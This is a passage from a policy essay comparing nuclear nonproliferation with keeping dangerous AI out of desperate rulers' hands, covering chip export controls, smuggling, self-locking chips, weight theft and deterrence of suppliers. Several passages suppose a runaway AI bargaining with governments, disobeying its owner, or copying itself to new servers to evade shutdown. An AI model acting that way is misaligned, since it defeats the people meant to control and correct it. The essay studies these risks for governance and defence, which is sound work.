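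Kemp also examined what countries had achieved in 21 centrifuge programmes, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). He concluded that present-day policies would not have stopped the earlier ones, MIT News reports. The career of Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, gives an idea of how long the work takes. Zippe had helped to develop the centrifuge as a prisoner in the Soviet Union. After his release in 1956, as Wood and colleagues recount, American intelligence officers found him and eventually persuaded him to repeat the work at the University of Virginia. He began there in 1958 and had working machines by 1960, but unlike a new team, he had already solved the main problems once.

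Small plants that use little power are also very hard to find, which weakens threats as well as denial. Kemp concludes that policy may have to return to the reasons governments want bombs.

Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, largely agreed. In his response, LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, he accepted that export controls will never be fully effective and supported a shift towards influencing what states want. He called this shift a rebalancing, which leaves a place for controls. But he doubted that one article would settle a question that had divided American specialists since 1945.

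Kemp's figures may make the task look too easy. They cover only countries that tried to build centrifuges, which may have been better equipped than the rest. Besides centrifuges, a country needs uranium, the chemistry to turn it into a gas, and a weapon design. Iran began work on centrifuges in the mid-1980s and soon had Khan's designs, yet it didn't enrich uranium on any scale until about 2007. Politics caused some of that delay, since Iran suspended enrichment for a time under an agreement with European governments, but technical trouble caused much of it.

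Not every method of enriching uranium gets easier over time. Acton, in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, describes an American programme to enrich uranium with lasers, which the company in charge abandoned in 1999 after 27 years and more than $2 billion. Only one old and fairly simple design has come within reach of many states.

If Kemp is even roughly right, though, denial alone cannot explain why only nine countries have the bomb, because far more could build a centrifuge. Most of the others must be holding back because they do not want the bomb, because an ally protects them, or because they fear the consequences. On that reading, threats and assurances have prevented more proliferation than denial has, and the countries that obeyed the rules provide little evidence for replacing threats with denial.

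### North Korea

North Korea is the clearest example of a state that the threat of isolation could not deter. The United States had little left to withdraw, because it had banned nearly all trade with North Korea since the Korean War. North Korea depended on the Soviet Union, which collapsed in 1991, and then on China. China could have hurt it badly but was unwilling to, because it feared that the country's collapse would be worse than a North Korean bomb.

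The first programme also needed little from abroad. North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, which started up in 1986, followed a design that Britain had published. It ran on natural uranium, which North Korea mines, so foreign suppliers could not stop it by withholding enriched fuel.

In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's plutonium-producing reactor. North Korea then agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. The freeze lasted about eight years. The threat of force and the offer probably both helped to bring it about, but the order of events doesn't show how much each contributed. The spent fuel stayed in North Korea, so the freeze paused the programme without removing the means to make a bomb. When the agreement broke down at the end of 2002, amid American accusations of a secret enrichment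 programme, North Korea expelled the inspectors and extracted the plutonium from the fuel. It tested its first bomb in 2006.

Denial may have slowed North Korea's uranium route to a bomb. The country bought centrifuge technology from Khan's network but did not show foreign visitors a working enrichment plant until 2010. Its secrecy makes it hard to know how much of the intervening time it spent looking for parts. International controls have since weakened, and an embargo that depends on several great powers can fail when one of them starts helping the target. *EU sanctions North Korean, Russian targets for supporting DPRK weapons programs* (Reddy, 2026) reports that in October the European Union sanctioned Russian entities it accuses of contributing to North Korea's weapons programmes.

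The same month, 11 countries and the European Union called for continued enforcement of UN sanctions. Yonhap's *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) reports North Korea's reply that pressure would not affect its position as a nuclear weapons state. Two decades of tests support this claim, though a government under sanctions has a strong incentive to make it.

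However, threats have continued to work against the use of nuclear weapons. North Korea has never used one, presumably because its leaders expect that doing so would destroy them. Although threats did not stop the regime from building the bomb, it still has a great deal to lose. According to ISSF's roundtable, Miller himself has written with Vipin Narang about why most theories of international relations failed to anticipate North Korea's success.

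### Iran

Iran's opponents have tried almost every method of stopping its nuclear programme. *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that the IAEA and Western governments believe Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. Iran says its work has always been peaceful. Fear of an American invasion probably helped to end the weapons programme, as Pauly's account suggests, but it didn't end uranium enrichment.

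Sanctions helped to produce the 2015 agreement, under which Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and took about two thirds of its centrifuges out of service. Threats and the promise of relief persuaded Iran to accept this form of denial, and once the material was gone, Iran would have needed many months to reverse course. The arrangement depended on continued relief. After the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions, Iran rebuilt its stock and by 2021 was enriching some uranium to 60 percent.

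Miller (2019) drew a lesson close to Pauly's. He recommended that governments give prompt and substantial sanctions relief when they reach a deal, and prioritize nuclear weapons over their other disputes with the country.

Sabotage at most delayed Iran's nuclear programme. Iran replaced the centrifuges that the Stuxnet worm broke, and the killing of several scientists didn't stop the work. In June 2025 Israel and the United States turned to bombing. *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports that a 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. This was by far the largest act of denial in the nuclear record, and it succeeded against the enrichment equipment.

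Bombing worked less well against Iran's uranium than against its enrichment plants. The IAEA estimates that when the bombing began, Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60 percent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Weapons grade is about 90 percent, but reaching 60 percent takes more than nine tenths of the work. A small hidden plant could do the rest, so the loss of the large plants is less decisive than it looks.

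The bombing also made Iran harder to monitor. Until then, Murphy writes, inspectors had access to all of Iran's declared nuclear sites, and the IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that morning, and they still have not seen the plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes an IAEA report of 13 November 2026 in which the agency acknowledges that it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the sites bombed in 2025.

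The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026 and attacked its nuclear sites for a second time. One of their main aims was to prevent an Iranian bomb. In June the two sides worked out an interim memorandum. Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and that the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Vice President JD Vance said that Iran had also accepted monitoring, according to Reuters' *Iran accepted nuclear monitoring in push for final deal, Vince says* (2026). Five months later the IAEA was still waiting to inspect Isfahan.

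*Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) reports that by late August the war was draining American weapons stocks and political support. In October Vance was still demanding a "meaningful" cut in Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. On 19 November Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany had called on Iran to restore inspectors' access because nobody had verified its stockpile of enriched uranium. CBS News' *Live Updates* from the same month reported that President Trump had called a deal to end the war unnecessary and that Iran had vowed to give up none of its enriched material.

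*Mission unaccomplished* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, presents the outcome as a victory, claiming that sanctions, sabotage, assassinations and war all failed to break Iran's nuclear programme. The outlet exists to make the government's case, and its claim ignores the wrecked plants. But Iran does seem to have kept its knowledge and may have kept much of its uranium.

Threats had some effect on Iran too. For years it enriched uranium to just short of weapons grade and, as far as inspectors could tell, did not build a bomb. It may have feared an attack if it went further, or it may have valued being close to a bomb as a bargaining chip. Two bombing campaigns have since weakened whichever motive it had. Iran was attacked while it had no bomb, and it can see that nobody has bombed nuclear-armed North Korea, so it has less reason to expect that restraint will keep it safe.

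### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A nuclear programme takes years, so it is no use to a ruler who expects to be overthrown within weeks. An AI that already exists could tempt such a ruler. Almost none of the governments in the nuclear record were that close to ruin when they made their choice. They were isolated, frightened or ambitious, but they expected to last long enough to benefit. The record is therefore a fair test of threats against governments that sanctions cannot hurt much, but a poor one for governments with nothing left to lose.

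Nuclear material is also easier to account for. Producing one bomb's worth of Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium, about 44 kg, takes roughly six tonnes of natural uranium. Inspectors can look for the mines, chemical works and centrifuge halls involved. The finished product is small enough to hide, but a given quantity can only be in one place, so Iran no longer had its stock after shipping it abroad.

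Unlike uranium, model weights can't be tracked by the kilogram, and a thief can copy them without removing the original. They are more like Khan's centrifuge drawings, the part of his business that export controls never recovered. But a government with the drawings still needed years of engineering, while one with stolen weights needs only suitable chips and people who can run the model, so denial depends much more on controlling the chips.

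Unlike a bomb, an AI could also bargain with its owner. The nearest nuclear parallel is Khan, whose customers were among the states with the fewest allies. But he was one man in one country, and his network collapsed once its members were exposed. A runaway AI like the one Shulman described could approach many governments at once in the same way, and arresting a middleman would not stop it.

Nuclear weapons and dangerous AI differ most after denial has failed. North Korea got its bomb, and other states went back to deterring its leaders from using it. That has worked so far because the leaders still decide whether to use the bomb, and they want to live. If a ruler hands his weapons to an AI that stops obeying him, there may be nobody in charge whom a threat could deter.

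## Keeping chips, model weights and access out of reach

Denying a ruler the capability to empower a dangerous AI can stop him even when he has nothing left to lose. He needs a model, chips to run it on and something for it to control. Other states can try to withhold each of these, but most of the methods take years to set up, and a ruler can become desperate in weeks.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they all eventually wanted to. Barnett works at MIRI and helped write its draft treaty. He starts from the treaty's limits on training and goes through the ways they could fail.

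### Why training is easier to stop than use

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Barnett writes that the trained model can then run on a single cluster of only a few chips. The weights of the top open models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte, so a copy fits on a portable drive.

A training project on that scale is hard to hide because it needs a large data centre and a lot of electricity, and it leaves a long trail of purchases. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would ban any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored data centres. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. At half that speed, which is more realistic, 16 of them would take about four years to reach 10^24 operations, the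 threshold at which the treaty would ban training altogether.

However, 16 H100s together have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold one of the top open models. A limit that makes secret training very slow therefore still lets someone run such a model in secret. States could lower the limit, but they would then have to find and monitor the much smaller clusters that many universities and small companies own.

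A ruler with one small cluster would get less from the AI than a ruler with a large data centre, because he could run only a few copies at once. They might help him plan a campaign or break into enemy networks, but they would be slow to design new weapons or build a better AI. Limiting his chips therefore makes the AI less likely to save him, even if it doesn't stop him from trying.

States also cannot undo training, because nobody can yet verify that a developer has deleted a model. A training run normally puts copies of the weights on many chips at once, and developers save many versions during the run. Even a tamper-proof record of the run would not prove that the weights were gone, because someone with access to the hardware, especially the developer, might recover them from physical traces such as power use. A government could destroy its only dangerous model and still be unable to convince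 its rivals that it had.

Meanwhile, training a model to a given level of ability takes fewer chips every year. According to the estimates Barnett collected, better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The highest estimate is for matching what others have already achieved, as a government far behind would be trying to do. The table shows how soon a training run that now takes thousands of chips would fit on 16, if the run takes as long as before and chips don't improve.

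| Chips needed now | Compute falls 3 times a year | 10 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.9 years | 2.8 years | 1.6 years |
| 100,000 | 8.0 years | 3.8 years | 2.1 years |

A government that waited this long could only reproduce today's models, and by then the leaders in AI would have much stronger ones. But a losing ruler would not need to match the leaders if today's best models, or next year's, are good enough to tempt him.

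Barnett argues that governments should act early because they will not be able to see the point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and before a model is trained, nobody knows what it will be able to do. The risk that a ruler will later become desperate is another reason to act early. Other states can refuse to sell chips to a government while it is secure. Once its ruler has model weights on a drive and 16 chips in a basement, the ruler has the means to use them, and other states must either persuade the ruler to give them up or take them by force. That kind of persuasion, called compellence, relies on threats that a ruined ruler will ignore.

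### Withholding the model

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty to prevent anyone from creating a dangerous model. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22, which 16 H100 chips could reach in about two weeks. Some models that anyone can already download took more training than the ban would allow, including DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 operations) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24).

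States would enforce these limits by looking for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and informers, and then gathering the large clusters into data centres that inspectors can watch. Barnett expects new chips to be much easier to track than old ones, because a few factories make nearly all of them. If states did not trust the monitoring equipment, they could switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors check that they are off, but they would then also lose the ordinary benefits of AI.

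Better algorithms would steadily weaken any limit on compute, so the treaty also restricts research that makes AI more capable or its training harder to monitor. Barnett thinks a pause of more than a few months would probably need a similar restriction. Few researchers can advance frontier AI, so other states might notice if a government recruited them for a secret project. But once AI systems can do this research, tracking human researchers will be much less useful.

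The limits could fail in several other ways. A developer could train one large model across many small, legal clusters linked over the internet. Internet companies might spot the traffic, though a skilled developer might disguise it. A government could hide chips before an expected ban, or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Barnett suggests diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, for a few uncooperative states. Such pressure could work on secure governments that might otherwise let their chips reach a desperate one.

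Limits on training also don't affect models that already exist. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed ones by some months. If that gap persists, keeping a dangerous capability closed will delay its spread by little more than those months, unless states also stop developers from publishing weights. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

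Theft could make the delay shorter still. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the thief shared the weights with only a few people, the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but they could hardly verify that nobody had made another copy. AI companies have been far from secure enough to keep out a determined state, as MIRI's research agenda warned in 2025. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

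A developer can also keep a model's weights and sell only access, which it can cut off at any time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reports that Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April because of the model's hacking ability. By June, Anthropic had released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, as it explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. In November, Amodei said the company would hold new frontier models back from general release until its misuse filters improved. Such restrictions are voluntary and can keep a capability from a ruler only while no other developer offers it.

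A developer with temporary access to a strong model can also gain something permanent through distillation, which means putting many questions to the model and training its own model on the answers. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026), three American security agencies accused companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba of "industrial-scale" distillation. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) quotes one American official who considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

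OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their limits on using their models' answers to train other models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026). Losing an account would hurt a company that needs it every day, but would matter much less to a government that has already collected the answers it wants. The model that government trains on them may still be weaker than the original.

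### Withholding the chips

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Until recently, Chinese companies could get around this legally by renting the same chips in other countries. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

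The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November, is meant to close this route. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in an arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these countries include China. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence to continue. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use.

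The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. American-owned companies there are exempt if the required reports are made. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) relay a report that Nvidia has told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. They also point out a gap: Chinese companies may still build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

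At the same time, the department formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licence requirement that it had never enforced. A list of risky countries is easier to administer than a worldwide rule, but it covers only the governments that look dangerous now. A friendly government can buy thousands of chips and still have most of them when it loses its wars or its allies a few years later.

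Smuggling weakens even the narrower controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and news reports that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the total, including undetected smuggling, is 660,000, roughly a third of China's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) traces some of the routes through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia.

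Customs records also suggest smuggling. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nanos and colleagues found an even larger mismatch between Chinese and Taiwanese figures. Part of that mismatch is innocent, because China records where a server was made while Taiwan records where it was sent, and the figures include ordinary servers. But the average price of servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia was so high that Nanos and colleagues think many must contain AI chips.

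Individual cases are hard to be sure about. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Chinese customers. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of the chips at other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

The controls limit how many models a country as large as China can train and how quickly, but they cannot stop it from running one. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's compute at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents by counting chips and 2.8 million by estimating how much work they do, but warns that both figures could be wrong. The lower figure is enough for almost 170,000 clusters of 16. Even the chips that Nvidia's auditors at first could not find would have made more than 3,000 such clusters.

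A small, isolated government has far fewer chips than China, but it needs fewer too. Even if an embargo limited it to one smuggled chip for every thousand of China's 660,000, it would still get 660 chips, or 41 clusters. The controls can realistically prevent it from training an AI and reduce how many copies it can run, but they are unlikely to prevent it from running one at all.

The supply is also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. To slow the spread, Barnett recommends selling chips mainly to large companies and letting small buyers rent computing power over the internet. The provider can then cut off a customer within minutes, without anyone having to find or bomb the chips. A ruler could get around this by renting through a front company, or by sending troops to seize the data centre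 if it is in his own country.

### Chips that report and chips that block

Some hardware can alert the authorities when someone has moved or misused a chip, and some can disable the chip. Only hardware that disables the chip can restrain a ruler who doesn't care about the consequences of being caught.

Most proposals for chip tracking involve reporting. In a ping-based check, trusted servers send a signal to a chip and time the reply. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is no more than 150 kilometres from the server. A slow reply is less informative, since the chip may have moved or the network may be congested.

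In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who studied five ways of checking a chip's location. He and his colleagues judged that only physical inspections and ping-based checks were accurate and secure enough. In more than ten million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more missing chips per dollar than pings did. Feldgoise says location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, though nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

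Congress is considering such a requirement in the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters use inspections, company declarations or location signals to show that chips have not been diverted. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements potentially infeasible in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, Nvidia's representatives told him the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the bill does not fit the way companies build, install and move chips.

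In mid-November, negotiators were considering the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill, with a final text due in December. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Laiba Rehman (2026) found two weaknesses in the version that a House committee passed in March. It allows periodic inspections but doesn't require them to be random or unannounced, so a smuggler could borrow chips or hide evidence before inspectors arrive. It also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the first requirements. Rehman has no legal training, but readers can check both points against the committee's version.

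Even perfect reporting may not stop desperate actors. In *Part III* of a study of hardware controls on AI, Aarne and Petrie (2025) observe that a chip that only reports cannot prevent a violation. Reporting works if the owner fears consequences such as sanctions or an end to further sales, and those most likely to misuse an AI are the least likely to care about these. It can still deter a dealer from reselling the chip to them.

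The alternative is a chip that blocks forbidden uses. Aarne and Petrie describe several versions. A chip could work only when it is close to a trusted landmark, or only with a licence that an outside authority renews regularly. It could also run only approved models or block its own use in large training runs. These restrictions would still apply to a stolen or smuggled chip. A similar system could block the transfer of a model's weights to any device outside an approved group.

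The length of a chip's licence would matter most in an emergency. A ruler who seizes a data centre a month before the rebels arrive may have all the time he needs if licences last three months, but if they last a week, the chips would stop working while he was still preparing. But shorter licences are riskier for honest users, because a lost connection or a political quarrel could shut down their hospitals and banks.

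Blocking has other weaknesses. A chip can detect a large training run, but not whether someone looking for flaws in a computer system intends to repair it or attack it. Older chips without the new controls could stay in use for years. A government that has physical possession of a data centre can also try to disable the controls. Barnett says monitoring systems are mostly prototypes that could not yet withstand an attack by a state.

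Randomly testing chips can protect a limit on large training runs much better than it can keep a ruler from getting a small cluster to run a model. Aarne and Petrie propose testing one in every thousand finished chips for signs of tampering. If a manufacturer slipped in 1,000 doctored chips, the tests would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. If it slipped in only 16, the chance would be 1.6 percent.

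### Withholding what the AI would control

A ruler usually already has an army, police and a treasury for the AI to control. Other states cannot withhold these, but they can build limits into some of the equipment he imports. Aarne and Petrie suggest drones that verifiably need human approval before they act, and DNA synthesis machines that will not make sequences from known dangerous pathogens.

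They consider the idea speculative for weapons. One unsolved problem is how to stop an owner from swapping the restricted processor for an ordinary one when a war begins, which is when a losing government would most want to. The idea may be more promising for laboratory machines, which a besieged government might struggle to replace. But a ruler could give an AI control of missiles he already has without importing anything.

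Other states have more control over what the AI can reach abroad. They could close foreign bank accounts, cancel cloud contracts and cut the network connections of the ruler's country, so that the AI would have to work mostly within that country's borders. They would need to prepare these steps in advance, because the AI may otherwise move money or copy itself elsewhere before they act.

Barnett warns that if a dangerous AI able to copy itself to new servers got loose, shutting it down could be extraordinarily difficult. A RAND study he cites considers shutting down the global internet, or setting off electromagnetic pulses at high altitude to disable electronics on the ground. Even the pulses might fail, because some data centres are shielded against them.

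### Objections to withholding AI

Denying access gives power to whoever controls the supply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would create some paths to authoritarian rule, but they think it would create fewer than the present course does. If chips needed regular licences, the licence issuer could shut down another country's computers during an unrelated dispute. Governments also have reason to suspect hidden flaws in foreign security systems. Aarne and Petrie recall the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

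They suggest that rival blocs could each build one of two control processors in every chip. The chip would lock if the two processors disagreed, so neither bloc could secretly take over the other's chips. Other countries could trust the arrangement as long as the two blocs didn't work together against them. But the treaty depends on the two leading powers working together, so smaller countries would want protection from both. Fixed public rules for withdrawing a licence would give them some protection, but would also slow the response to a threat that nobody had foreseen.

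Another objection is that refusing to sell chips pushes rivals to make their own. If they succeed, suppliers lose their leverage and the new factories are harder to monitor. The United States partly accepted this argument in December 2025, when it allowed sales to China of the H200, a more powerful successor to the H100. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds that these sales help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term but do not appear to have changed China's effort to replace American chips.

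This suggests that relaxing the controls would not keep China dependent. The test is weak, though, because only about 40,000 H200s have reached mainland China under the new policy, by Grunewald's estimate, and Chinese leaders know that Washington could stop the sales again. Barnett would focus more on controlling chipmaking machines, since new manufacturing methods have historically taken decades to mature. A small country losing a war has no prospect of building such an industry, but a great power with its own chips might supply it, much as the European Union accuses Russian entities of helping North Korea. Keeping chips from small countries therefore requires China's cooperation as well as America's.

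The hardest objection is that denial can produce the desperation it is meant to guard against. Suppose a government has a baseline of 0.5, an AI has a 30 percent chance of giving it what it wants, and punishment is certain. The government obeys the rule. An embargo then damages its economy and leaves it far behind its rivals, lowering its baseline to 0.2. If the embargo also cuts the AI's chance of success to 10 percent, the government still obeys. If smugglers keep that chance at 25 percent, the government breaks the rule, so an embargo that hurts the country but fails to keep chips out is worse than none.

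In 1941, Japan's oil stock shrank every month. Chips do not run out in the same way, and better algorithms let their owner do more with them each year. A country under a chip embargo would still fall behind if its rivals kept buying new chips at the present rate, so it might gamble while the gap was small. If all countries accepted the same limits on training, the embargoed country would have less reason to fear falling behind. But its rivals would still have more chips for ordinary use, which also affects economic and military strength.

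Renting out computing power could reduce the harm. Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries that join the treaty access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A government that ran its hospitals and factories on rented chips would have more to lose, and the suppliers could cut off its access if it broke the rule. The suppliers would have to make the offer before imposing an embargo, because a government that has already lost access to chips has little reason to trust a promise of continued access to rented ones.

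## Threatening suppliers and subordinates instead of the leader

A ruler who expects rebels to kill him has little to fear from a foreign court, but the dealer who sells him chips may have a business, a family and decades of freedom to lose. The ruler needs people to supply and install the chips, run the AI model and connect it to his weapons. Indirect deterrence means threatening those people. This does not change his mind, but he cannot use the AI if enough of them refuse.

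Efforts to keep chips from the leader already depend on deterring sellers with the threat of punishment. An export ban works because sellers fear prison, fines or the loss of their own supplies; it does not physically stop them from shipping a server. Chips that lock themselves are an exception, because they would not work for the leader even if a seller were willing to supply them.

A dealer refuses to sell if the loss he expects from getting caught outweighs the profit he expects from the sale. Suppose his freedom and his legitimate business are worth $20 million to him, and that he would also forfeit his profit if caught. A 5 percent risk of getting caught is enough to deter a sale that would earn him $1 million, but the risk has to be above 60 percent to deter one that would earn him $30 million. A government that has money and expects to fall can afford to offer the larger sum.

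### Terrorists and the people who support them

*Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2006) argues that ordinary threats can work on some of those who support a terrorist attack. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many scholars and the Bush administration had held that deterrence would not work on terrorists because they were irrational, willing to die, or too hard to find. But a large attack needs many people besides the bomber, such as financiers and logistics experts, and sometimes a friendly government. Some of these supporters are less committed and easier to find.

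They also advised punishing people early in the process. Someone who would die for a plan that was sure to succeed may not risk prison for one that will probably fail. If a plot has a one in ten chance of success when planning begins and nine in ten on the day it is carried out, the expected penalty needed to deter a supporter at the start is a ninth of that needed on the day. Early steps are harder to detect, but the threat can work even if detection is less likely. For AI, this favours penalties for supplying a secret data centre over penalties for helping to run it once it is finished.

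Even people who will die for a cause may hold back to protect it. Trager and Zagorcheva tested this on the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, which was fighting for Muslim self-rule in the southern Philippines. The group fought on after the army captured its main base in 2000. It had let foreign militants train in its camps, including members of Jemaah Islamiah, al-Qaeda's South-East Asian ally. After 2001 the American and Philippine governments threatened to have the group listed as a foreign terrorist organisation, which would restrict its fundraising. Meanwhile, the Philippine government was negotiating with it and seemed willing to meet many of its demands, so the group had something to lose.

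In November 2002 the Front promised to help the authorities arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaeda and Jemaah Islamiah. It later gave the army intelligence about Abu Sayyaf, a kidnapping gang with ties to al-Qaeda. The two governments had also attacked Abu Sayyaf directly. A six-month operation in 2002 killed several hundred of its members, but most of its leaders survived and the group moved to another island.

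The Front is a fairly good test because it had worked with al-Qaeda before, so lack of interest alone doesn't explain its later restraint. But peace talks had begun before 2001, and in October 2003 American officials were still warning it to cut its ties with Jemaah Islamiah or lose $30 million in aid for its region. Abu Sayyaf is also an imperfect comparison, since it seems to have fought mainly for ransom money and had fewer political hopes to threaten.

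*Deterrence and Coercion of Non-State Actors* (Payne, Bar and colleagues, 2008) studied ten conflicts between states and armed groups and found that threats had worked in some of them, though often only for a time. States sometimes put pressure on a group's host or patron. Israel, for example, pressed Lebanon to restrain Hezbollah, but the Lebanese government was weak, and threatening a host achieves little if it cannot control the group.

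Trager and Zagorcheva note in a footnote that deterring particular individuals weakens a group only if it has trouble replacing them, and terrorist groups often have little trouble. This condition matters a great deal for AI.

### States that supply the means

A terrorist group would almost certainly have to get a nuclear weapon, or the material for one, from a state. *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* (Litwak, 2016) therefore recommends threatening the states that could supply either. President Bush said after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006 that the United States would hold North Korea "fully accountable" if it passed on nuclear weapons or material. The Obama administration later applied the same words to any state that helped terrorists get weapons of mass destruction.

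The United States did not enforce Bush's warning when it was first tested. In 2007 it had evidence that North Korea had helped Syria build a reactor. Israel bombed the reactor that September, but the United States did not retaliate against North Korea. Much of the work had taken place before the warning, so the case does not show that North Korea ignored it. Litwak would make the threat more explicit, warning that a deliberate transfer to terrorists could lead the United States to overthrow the regime without using nuclear weapons. Sanctions hardly frighten North Korea's leaders, but they have a great deal to lose if they are overthrown.

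Careless states are a harder problem. Investigators may be able to trace nuclear material to the country that made it, and Litwak thinks fear of being identified could persuade a government such as Pakistan's to guard its stocks better. His critics reply that a threatened government would have a reason to conceal a theft just when others needed to know about it. The United States also could not plausibly attack Russia over a stolen warhead. Litwak's answer is to keep the threat vague, so that it encourages better security without committing anyone to retaliate.

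Both objections apply to stolen model weights. A developer or its government might hide a theft during the hours when other states could still cut off the thief's access to computers. It is also harder to trace the supplier of weights than the supplier of uranium. Investigators might recognise a stolen model, but they could not tell from this who handed it over, because anyone who has the weights can copy them. A deliberate sale of weights to a ruler at war is easier to punish, unless the seller is also desperate.

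### Subordinates who might disobey

On 19 March 1945, twelve days after American troops first crossed the Rhine, Hitler ordered the destruction of all industry, transport and supplies in Germany that the enemy could use. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, had already argued that Germans would need these to survive after the war. He urged generals, regional party leaders and factory owners not to obey. On 30 March he persuaded Hitler to put his ministry in charge of carrying out the order and to let him disable factories instead of destroying them. The army still blew up many bridges, but most of the industry that had survived the bombing and fighting remained standing.

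Much of this story, like the one about nerve agents, comes from Speer himself. Biographers including Martin Kitchen and Magnus Brechtken have argued that he exaggerated his part in many such stories. Factory owners and local officials had their own reasons to save their plants and towns, and the Allied advance left little time for demolition. The historian Heinrich Schwendemann also pointed to a memorandum of 18 March in which Speer called for drastic measures to defend Germany at the Rhine and the Oder. This is hard to reconcile with the image of Speer as already working only for peace.

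The case is good evidence that a ruined leader cannot count on subordinates who expect to outlive him, but weak evidence that foreign threats make subordinates disobey. The people who saved the factories seem to have acted mainly to protect what they would need after the war. The Allies had threatened in 1943 to punish those who committed atrocities, yet guards were still killing concentration camp prisoners on forced marches in the last weeks of the war.

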